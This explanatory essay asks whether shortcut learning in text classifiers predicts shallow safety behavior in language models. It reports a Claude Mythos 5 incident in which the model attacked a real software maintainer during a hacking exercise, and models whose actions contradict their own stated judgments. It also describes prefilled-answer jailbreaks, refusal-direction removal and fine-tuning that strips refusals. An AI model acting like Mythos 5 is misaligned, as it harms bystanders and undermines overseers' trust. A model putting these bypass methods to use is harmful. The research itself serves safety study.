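# Whether Shortcut Learning in Text Classifiers Predicts Shallow Safety Behavior in Language Models

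## Shortcut learning and how language models are trained to be safe

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to pick up rules that give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Researchers have documented it most thoroughly in text classifiers, which are programs that sort pieces of text under labels. Several classifiers with impressive scores turned out to be reacting to a few telltale words. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are trained at a late stage to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. One might suspect that this safety training teaches similar rules, so that a model refuses a request because it contains alarming words, whatever its purpose. How reasonable this suspicion is depends on what went wrong with the classifiers and what safety training consists of.

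### The intended rule and the shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an answer. Some rules fail on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. The rules that do well on both include the intended rule and shortcuts, and only systematically different data can distinguish them.

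"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes were moved elsewhere it could only guess, because it had learned their positions. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favored shape over position or over the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Which solution is "intended" therefore depends on what people want from the system and cannot be determined from the data alone.

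Image classifiers and systems that learn from rewards also learn shortcuts. A network that recognizes cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it would never lose.

Shortcuts in text usually rely on surface cues, which are features of wording, format or position that a model can detect without understanding what the text asks for. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) lists the common ones: particular words (especially negations), overlap between two passages, the position where an answer tends to appear, and style.

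### What the inference classifiers had learned

The classic evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled *entailment* because it follows from the premise. A hypothesis saying that the pets are sitting on a couch is a *contradiction*, and one saying that some puppies are chasing a stick is *neutral* because it might or might not be true. Researchers cared about the task because it seemed impossible to do well without understanding both sentences.

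For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the largest early dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. A successor, MultiNLI, used the same method across more genres. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and word pairs. The question has no sensible answer without the premise, yet the classifier labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

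The crowd workers' writing habits gave clues to the labels. They often contradicted a premise by negating something, so "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction. To write something that followed from the premise, they replaced specifics with general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses were longer and often added a purpose clause. Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for surface cues like these, which go with a label because of how people made the dataset. The example of the dogs in the field may have contributed to these habits, since it appeared in the workers' instructions and shows several of them.

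In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version of the experiment on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.00% against 34.28% on SNLI. On one dataset it also beat the best published system, which had access to both sentences. It did not beat the baseline on the other four, which were also the smallest, with roughly ten thousand examples or fewer. It is therefore unclear whether those four were free of artifacts or too small for the model to find any.

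A classifier that sees the whole input may not rely on a cue just because a classifier that sees only part of the input can use it. Gururangan and colleagues partly tested whether full classifiers rely on such cues by splitting the test sets into the items their partial-input classifier got right and the items it got wrong. The best of three strong models they retrained scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The large drop shows that artifacts were a good part of what that model had learned, but they were not all of it, since 72.7% is still far above chance on a three-way choice.

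McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this more directly. They guessed which rules a classifier might have adopted, then wrote a test, called HANS, that includes cases where those rules fail. The simplest rule is that a premise implies any sentence built from its own words. It correctly gives *entailment* for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the sentence "The actor paid the judge". If the two people in the premise are swapped, the rule still gives *entailment*, which is now wrong. Two narrower rules apply only when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, half of which the rule gets right, and tried four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large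 amount of ordinary text, which scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test.

| Rule: a premise implies... | MultiNLI training cases for / against | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | 2,158 / 261 | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | 1,274 / 72 | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | 1,004 / 58 | 98% | 16% |

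Random guessing would have scored 50% in every cell of the last two columns. Human volunteers did about equally well on both kinds of item (75% and 77%), so the items that broke the rules were not simply harder.

Two further findings from McCoy and colleagues bear on what safety training might do. First, BERT most likely had the grammatical knowledge it needed, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that knowledge. Other work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, which is enough to work out who paid whom. Second, when the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy improved less consistently on sentence types that they held out of training. After seeing passive sentences only in cases where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT misclassified every passive sentence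 where it did, which suggests that it had replaced one shortcut with another.

The most complete collapse came on a different task, argument reasoning comprehension, in which the system reads a reason and a claim and must pick the unstated assumption that connects them. For example, if the reason is "it is raining" and the claim is "you should take an umbrella", the system should pick "getting wet is bad" over "getting wet is good". *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded from its models' poor results that looking at words and phrases could not solve the task. BERT later reached 77% accuracy in its best run, three points below untrained people.

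Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT understood the arguments it was tested on. They gave it only the two candidate assumptions, without the argument, and its best run still reached 71%. BERT relied on words like "not". Across the whole dataset, "not" appeared in only one of the two candidates in 64% of the items, and choosing that candidate was right in 61% of those items. It was one cue among many, and in the test set it was barely useful by itself.

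Negating the claim (you should *not* take an umbrella) makes the wrong assumption the right one. Niven and Kao used this to add a negated twin for every item, so that any word that marked a correct choice in one item marked an incorrect choice in its twin. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is a fair reading of this experiment, though the training set had only 1,210 items, and a model trained on so few might be expected to learn the easiest cues.

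### Why the ordinary tests missed it

All of these datasets had a held-out test set, made up of examples the model never saw in training. But test sets are usually made by collecting all the data first and setting part of it aside, so the same workers, following the same instructions, write both parts. If "nobody" goes with contradiction in the training set, it does so in the test set too, and a classifier that relies on the word scores well. This kind of test can reveal that a model has memorized its training examples, but not that it has learned the habits of the people who wrote them.

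In each case, researchers exposed the shortcut by deliberately changing the relation between cue and label. They hid the premise, wrote sentences where the overlap rule fails, or added a mirrored copy of each example. Removing the easy items works less well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a new artifact.

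These results are dated because the models are from 2019 or earlier and are tiny by present standards. Du and colleagues report that larger versions of the same models generalized somewhat better. But a high score on data from the same source as the training data still does not show which rule the model used to get it.

### How developers train a model to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It learns about both harmful and harmless things, but develops no particular tendency to refuse requests. Safety training comes afterwards, and its basic steps have been public since 2022.

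The simplest step is supervised. Developers collect harmful requests and pair each with a refusal, collect harmless requests and pair each with a proper answer, and train the model to reproduce the paired text. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training reduces as a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers)

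Each loss measures how improbable the desired text is under the model. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and raising it emphasizes safety more, at some risk to usefulness. The formula contains no information about why a request belongs in one group or the other, so the model has to learn that from the examples.

Demonstrations are expensive to write, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose a perfect one. Preference training makes use of this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, for a supervised stage with some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The rankings then served to train a reward model, a second model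 that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair of answers its loss is

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead. The scores then have a plain meaning: a lead of two points predicts that people will choose that answer about 88% of the time. The human judgments underneath are noisy, for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

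In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that please the reward model more than they please people. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

total reward = reward-model score − λ × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its outputs have moved from where they began. The penalty can be small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set λ at 0.001, with a drift usually below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. When two answers differ by 0.1 points, people would choose the higher-scoring one about 52 or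 53 times in 100. Bai, Jones and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the training method, but they did little to train refusal because they put helpfulness first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained for harmlessness directly. They asked crowd workers to provoke the model into harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and to pick the *more* harmful of two responses at each turn. The first batch contained 42,000 of these comparisons and 44,000 for helpfulness. When the researchers began selecting which workers to keep, roughly twenty workers accounted for about 80% of the data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) later replaced the human judgments of harmlessness with judgments from a model.

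Developers have since varied this training method. *RISA* (2026) describes direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference pairs with a classification objective and needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Other developers train on written reasoning that justifies each decision to refuse or comply. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found across three open models that the training method, as well as the data, changed how a model computes a refusal internally.

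### Guard models

Many products supplement the assistant's own training with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or harmful. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an early one from Meta in *Llama Guard*. They took prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, had another model write a mixture of compliant and refusing responses, and asked an in-house team to label the results under six categories of harm. This gave 13,997 labeled prompts and responses. They then trained a language model with seven billion parameters to output "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the category.

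For their main in-house test, they split the data at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for testing, the same kind of split that had hidden the artifacts in SNLI. They also tested on two public datasets built by other groups, which was a better check, although neither dataset was designed to separate a particular cue from harm. Guard models are text classifiers, so the older findings apply to them almost directly, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) identifies a shortcut in such models.

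The assistant is harder to compare with text classifiers because it writes answers, whereas the inference models chose labels, and its reward depends on everything it writes. Yet Bai and colleagues reported behavior in their early models that resembles shortcut learning. Many of the models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed the least displeasure. Bai and colleagues suggested that a flat refusal probably earns a very good score on red-teaming prompts, and that learning to give one "just requires learning to classify harmful requests". If they are right, safety training includes a classification problem, with examples that a small group of people wrote on request. The question is then whether the findings on text classifiers help predict what safety training teaches.

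## What it can mean to call safety behavior shallow

Researchers who call a model's safety behavior "shallow" may mean any of at least five things:

1. The model refuses or complies according to surface cues in the request, such as alarming words.
2. Safety training mostly changed the first few words of the model's answers.
3. Refusal runs through very few components inside the model.
4. A little further training removes the model's refusals.
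5. The model behaves safely in what it writes to a user but not in what it does when it can act.

Each claim needs its own test, and a model can fail one test while passing the others. The findings on text classifiers bear directly only on the claim about surface cues.

### Surface cues in the request

BERT's labels for pairs of sentences depended largely on how many words the sentences shared. A safety-trained model's refusals might similarly depend on words such as "kill" or "poison". A rewording test can check this by changing either the wording or the intent of a request, keeping the other fixed, and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Wording can be a poor guide to intent, since someone may harmlessly ask how to kill a frozen computer program, and a swindler can ask for a warm letter to a lonely pensioner without using an alarming word.

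A test of refusals needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a model could get a perfect score on harmful requests alone by refusing everything, or on harmless requests alone by refusing nothing. *XSTest*, a benchmark of 450 prompts, therefore includes both harmless prompts that sound dangerous and similar prompts that are unsafe. A good score on both kinds only rules out reliance on the cues that the prompts vary, so testers have to guess the likely cues in advance, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT.

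### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the request and what it has written so far. Safety training shifts these probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer the shift occurs.

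They compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. For 330 harmful requests, they had a jailbroken model write harmful answers. They then ran both versions over the same requests and answers, and at each token measured how far the two versions' predictions differed:

difference at token k = KL(safety-trained model's probabilities ‖ pretrained model's probabilities), given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

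In both models, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained version continued it much as the pretrained version would have.

A second experiment used pretrained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma that had received no safety training. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When the researchers made every answer begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing a refusal seldom turns into compliance, and the models had already learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore produce good results on the usual tests just by making such openings likely. The safety-trained Llama-2 did open with "I cannot" or "I apologize"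 on 96.1% of the requests.

A little arithmetic shows why training might stop there:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second factor stays at 1. The usual training methods do almost nothing to lower the second factor. People who write demonstrations do not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only answers that the language model produces, and a language model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces an answer that begins harmfully.

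The corresponding test is to supply the beginning of a harmful answer and see whether the model recovers. The safety-trained Llama-2 gave harmful content in 42.1% of cases when supplied with five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when supplied with forty. Qi and colleagues then trained it further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer gives way to a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the model's general usefulness declined only slightly. At least in this model, the weakness came from a gap in the training data, and adding a small number of examples fixed much of it.

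The weakness seen in Llama-2 and the first Gemma models still exists. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this recent open model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers supplied the start of its answer. Developers can reduce this weakness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with the standard form on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, the staged version raised average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0.

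Qi and colleagues call the reliance on opening words a shortcut. Like the classifiers' shortcuts, it is an easy way for training to reach its target, and ordinary tests miss it. But the classifiers' shortcuts were rules for choosing a label from an input, and the token-by-token comparison does not show how Llama-2 selects the requests it begins to refuse. The selection might depend on alarming words or on a sound reading of the request's purpose, and the measurements would be the same in either case.

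### A single direction inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space sometimes corresponds to a recognizable property of the text, such as its language or sentiment. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, for a direction that controls refusal.

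They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

candidate direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They did this at every layer, and at each of the few token positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, which gave them many candidates. They then tested the candidates on 64 further instructions. The refusal direction is the candidate that was best at stopping refusals when they erased it and causing refusals when they added it, while changing little else.

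The main experiments used 100 harmful and 100 harmless new instructions. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of the harmful ones and answered the harmless ones. Erasing the direction from their activations made them refuse far less and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B then refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

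Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but some of their own results suggest that "necessary" is a little strong. On a separate benchmark, they tested models whose weights they had edited to keep the direction from appearing. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its usual system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but to only 22.6% with it, so something other than the direction could evidently still hold back harmful answers. For Qwen 7B, the prompt made little difference.

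Given later work, "few components" describes the evidence better than "one component". According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper explains this by a core of internal features that all the kinds share, with other features shaping the style of each refusal. Nguyen and colleagues found that the training method also matters, and some newer methods aim to spread refusal more widely.

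Anyone who has a model's weights can exploit this kind of shallowness. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary from the US military academy at West Point, discusses how terrorists might use "abliterated" models, which are open models with their refusals removed.

The refusal direction gives only limited support to the classifier analogy. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in vocabulary as well as purpose, and the subtraction captures any difference between the two averages. Either a crude word detector or an accurate judgment about what the user wants could therefore activate the direction.

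### A little further training

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it a little more on their own examples. Researchers can test whether safety behavior survives by comparing the attack success rate before and after. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the model's weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

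Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Fine-tuning the same model to summarize conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, and fine-tuning it to write database queries raised it to 15.4%. Training on school mathematics problems raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma's rate started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% on all three tasks. The effect thus depends heavily on the model and the task. These figures, too, come from models that developers have long since replaced.

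Qi and colleagues link the effect to the opening words, because harmful fine-tuning changed the model's probabilities most over the first few tokens. They tried a form of fine-tuning that penalizes changes to the first five tokens heavily and later changes only lightly. With this method, harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Limiting changes to the opening tokens therefore preserved most of the safety behavior in these two models. Llama-2 still learned to summarize conversations almost as well as before.

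It is less clear what easy removal reveals about the original behavior. Suppose a model translates French into excellent English. Fine-tuning on a few examples might be enough to make it reply to every French sentence with a joke instead, but that would not show that it had been translating by surface cues. Fine-tuning can change how a model uses an ability while leaving the ability in place. The results on Llama-2 show that its refusals were fragile, which matters a great deal to anyone who releases a model's weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, but they do not show how the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

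### Words and actions

Many people now use language models as agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages through software tools. Classic safety-training data consist of requests and written answers, so a model might learn to write refusals without learning to hold back from harmful actions. The most direct test would give the same model the same requests in a chat and in a setting where it can act, then compare what it does.

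The evaluation company Arena published a large test of open models as agents in December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). From 180,000 real conversations, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen models each tried every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether the tested models had helped. On average, the tested models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate varied widely, with 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts at the same request, the average rose to 28.8%.

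Models complied in 26.9% of runs that they started by using a tool, compared with 2.1% of runs that they started by writing text. The first move may simply be an early sign of the outcome, since a model that is going to comply will tend to start work and one that is going to refuse will tend to start with an explanation. The difference therefore may not reflect a gap between words and actions. More suggestively, in 29.5% of cases a model used a tool but refused in the end. How much that matters depends on whether the tool did anything harmful or only listed some files, for example. 凤凰网 gives no chat results for the same requests, and Arena, which calls the ranking a preview, has not yet tested closed models in this way.

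*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a benchmark in which three AI systems controlled real robot arms and received instructions for five hazardous tasks. The researchers counted 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of those came from one system refusing one task. This benchmark also has no matching chat test, so the low number could reflect a general tendency not to refuse these tasks.

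The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did compare a model's statements with its actions. In July 2026 it had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

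Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in simulation for the Institute. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code. Then they edited the model's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue from each edited summary or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

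With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still went on to attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment.

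Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not test this. They also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for claiming that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. If that reasoning drove the attacks, working on the task changed what the model concluded about its situation, so the model did not merely fail to act on a correct conclusion. Under either explanation, the model's answers to direct questions predicted its behavior poorly. The experiment also differs from a test of refusal, because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to hurt anyone and it chose a harmful way to pursue a permitted goal.

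### Why none of the claims implies another

Safety behavior can be shallow in one sense without being shallow in the others. For example, a model could refuse whenever a request contains a word from a fixed list. It could repeat this check before every token it writes and every tool it uses, and the check could be spread across so many components that neither a targeted edit nor a little fine-tuning can remove it. This behavior would be shallow only in that rewording a request easily gets past it.

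Now imagine a model that reads the intent behind every request perfectly. Its refusals could still be shallow in any of the other four ways:

- It might apply its judgment only to the opening of a reply or a task, so that anyone who supplied the opening would get the rest.
- It might apply its judgment throughout, but by way of one direction that a person with access to the weights could erase.
- Its refusals might run through hundreds of components, all of which a short course of fine-tuning would change.
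- It might refuse reliably in conversation and never apply the same judgment to its use of tools.

Real models can also have some of these properties without others. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings, fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety behavior, although often to a lesser degree. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looked for signs of harm in the activations of models that were partway through harmful answers. The signal was faint at the tokens the models had just written but strong when the researchers inserted a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and it grew clearer as the harmful answer got longer. A model can therefore keep producing harmful text while its activations contain signs of the harm. *Minionese* describes a similar result by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal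 direction.

The properties can still be connected in a particular model. For instance, protecting the first few tokens of Llama-2's responses made its refusals much harder to train away. But researchers had to find that connection by experiment, and it might not hold in a model trained differently.

The experiments on text classifiers varied the input and observed the label. For safety training, they directly predict that a model will decide whether to refuse based on cues that usually accompany harmful requests, and will make mistakes when a harmful request lacks those cues or a harmless one contains them. An inference classifier produces only a label, so the experiments could not test whether a model's safety depends on the opening words of its response or extends to its use of tools. They also did not establish how many components carried out BERT's rule. McCoy and colleagues did change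 BERT's behavior with further training, but that does not show the original rule was shallow, because further training can change sound rules too. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compliance when the opening of its response is supplied is a serious weakness, but it therefore gives almost no support to the prediction about cues.

SNLI's test set was too similar to its training set to expose the shortcut, and safety tests can have the same problem. If a test always has the model begin its answer to a harmful request from scratch, it cannot show whether the model would recover from an answer that had started badly. Testing a model only in chat also doesn't show what it would do with tools.

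## The case that safety training teaches surface cues

The inference classifiers learned surface cues because of regularities in the data that people had written for them. The case that safety training has the same effect also starts from the data, and its strongest version has four premises:

1. Training changes a model in whatever way lowers the loss, and the loss measures only the model's outputs, whatever rule produced them.
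2. In safety data, the wording of a request predicts whether the model should refuse almost as well as the intent behind the request does.
3. When two features both predict the right output, models learn the simpler one first.
4. The standard tests contain the same cues as the training data.

If all four are true, a model in safety training will learn to refuse requests based on their wording, and its test scores will not show this.

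The first premise is hard to dispute, since it only describes how the loss works. The third is easier to overlook, but the argument fails without it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, try to manage with less. They write the condition for learning a shortcut as

I(surface feature; label) ≫ I(intent; label)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Taken literally, this can't happen in a correctly labeled dataset. If the labels follow intent, intent predicts them perfectly and no surface feature can do better. A cue can win only by being easier to learn.

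Suppose a cue gives the right output for 95% of the training examples and the model learns it early. Only the other 5% then push the model toward using intent. Training may stop before those examples have much effect, or the model may memorize them one by one. BERT is a precedent, because it relied on word overlap even though it probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better.

### How well wording predicts the label

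Very simple programs can sort harmful prompts from harmless ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports results for naive Bayes classifiers that only counted single words and word pairs. Across various combinations of datasets, they labeled between 84% and 100% of prompts correctly, with most scores above 95%. By comparison, the SNLI classifier that was given only the hypotheses was 67% accurate.

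The comparison makes safety data look worse than they are. The SNLI classifier could use only artifacts, whereas the words of a request are evidence of what it asks for. Someone who writes "ransomware" is probably asking about ransomware. The naive Bayes scores show that a model could do very well by counting words, but they don't distinguish words that name a harm from words that merely tend to appear near them.

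To find individual cues, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, ranked words by local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here w is a word and y is a label. The first factor, p(w, y), is how often they occur together. The fraction compares how common the label is among prompts containing the word with how common it is overall.

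Imagine a dataset of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, in which "Write" appears in 360 harmful prompts and 40 safe ones. The word and the harmful label occur together in 36% of prompts. Of the 400 prompts with the word, 90% are harmful, compared with 50% of all prompts. With natural logarithms,

LMI("Write", harmful) = 0.36 × log(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.21

A model that refused every prompt containing "Write" and answered all the others would be right about 360 harmful prompts and 460 safe ones, or 82% of the total. A word that appeared in ten harmful prompts and no safe ones would always indicate a harmful prompt, but its LMI would be only 0.007, and refusing on that word alone would be right 51% of the time. LMI thus gives more weight to common words, which can lower the loss on many examples at once.

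Tasawong and colleagues applied the formula to the training data of WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard model. The five items most strongly tied to the safe label were a question mark and four words typical of questions. Safe prompts in this dataset tend to be questions, such as one asking how to crush the competition, while harmful prompts tend to be commands, such as one to write a blog post shaming a teenager. Language models generated much of the data, and generated examples often repeat the same patterns. Whether a prompt is a question or a command doesn't determine whether it is harmful.

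Refusals in answers can also serve as surface cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* audits the answers to harmful prompts in two training sets for guard models. In WildGuard's data, all 10,651 refusals were labeled "harmless". In the data for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that write out their reasoning, 19,636 of 19,750 refusals were. This is probably because people often build such datasets by collecting harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training. But an answer can open with a refusal and then supply the harmful information, and these guards saw almost no examples of that in training.

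The fourth premise also has some support. Labelbox's *The AI safety illusion* describes AdvBench and HarmBench, two common sets of harmful test requests, as overusing words that trigger refusals.

### Whether guard models use the cues

Tasawong and colleagues first made prompts from between 1 and 100 of the words most strongly associated with the harmful label. These prompts contained no request, so the researchers counted every rejection as a mistake. WildGuard and a second guard, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of them as the number of words grew, compared with prompts made of random words. This suggests that the guards respond to surface cues, but it is not obvious how a guard should treat a list of alarming words.

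The reverse experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers added up to 100 words tied to the safe label to 683 harmful prompts without changing the prompts' meaning. NemoGuard then missed as many as 135 of them and WildGuard 20. The guards' scores on the original prompts suggest they would have missed about 40 and 5, respectively, without the added words. The added words clearly weakened NemoGuard, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the harmful prompts.

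WildGuard's results across six benchmarks are similarly mixed. In the table below, recall is the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard rejected, and precision is the share of its rejections that were correct. The other columns show the average percentage of words in a prompt that LMI associates with the safe label and with the harmful label.

| Dataset | Words in harmful prompts: safe-tied / harmful-tied | Recall | Words in safe prompts: safe-tied / harmful-tied | Precision |
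|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 9.6 / 34.4 | – | 33.0 / 16.5 | – |
| WildGuardTest | 10.6 / 34.7 | 85.1% | 17.5 / 27.6 | 92.6% |
| XSTest | 36.2 / 13.5 | 91.5% | 29.4 / 13.2 | 98.4% |
| OR-Bench | 18.4 / 28.3 | 99.2% | 14.6 / 29.8 | 39.9% |
| JailbreakBench | 2.5 / 34.3 | 99.0% | 3.7 / 31.2 | 68.8% |
| ToxicChat | 8.5 / 30.5 | 91.2% | 10.7 / 23.8 | 57.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.4 / 24.7 | 95.8% | 7.3 / 26.3 | 58.2% |

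Tasawong and colleagues point out that WildGuard's precision was highest on XSTest, where the safe prompts have a similar mix of words to those in its training data. On OR-Bench, where the safe prompts contain many more words associated with harmful prompts, most of its rejections were wrong. Both results are consistent with WildGuard relying on keywords.

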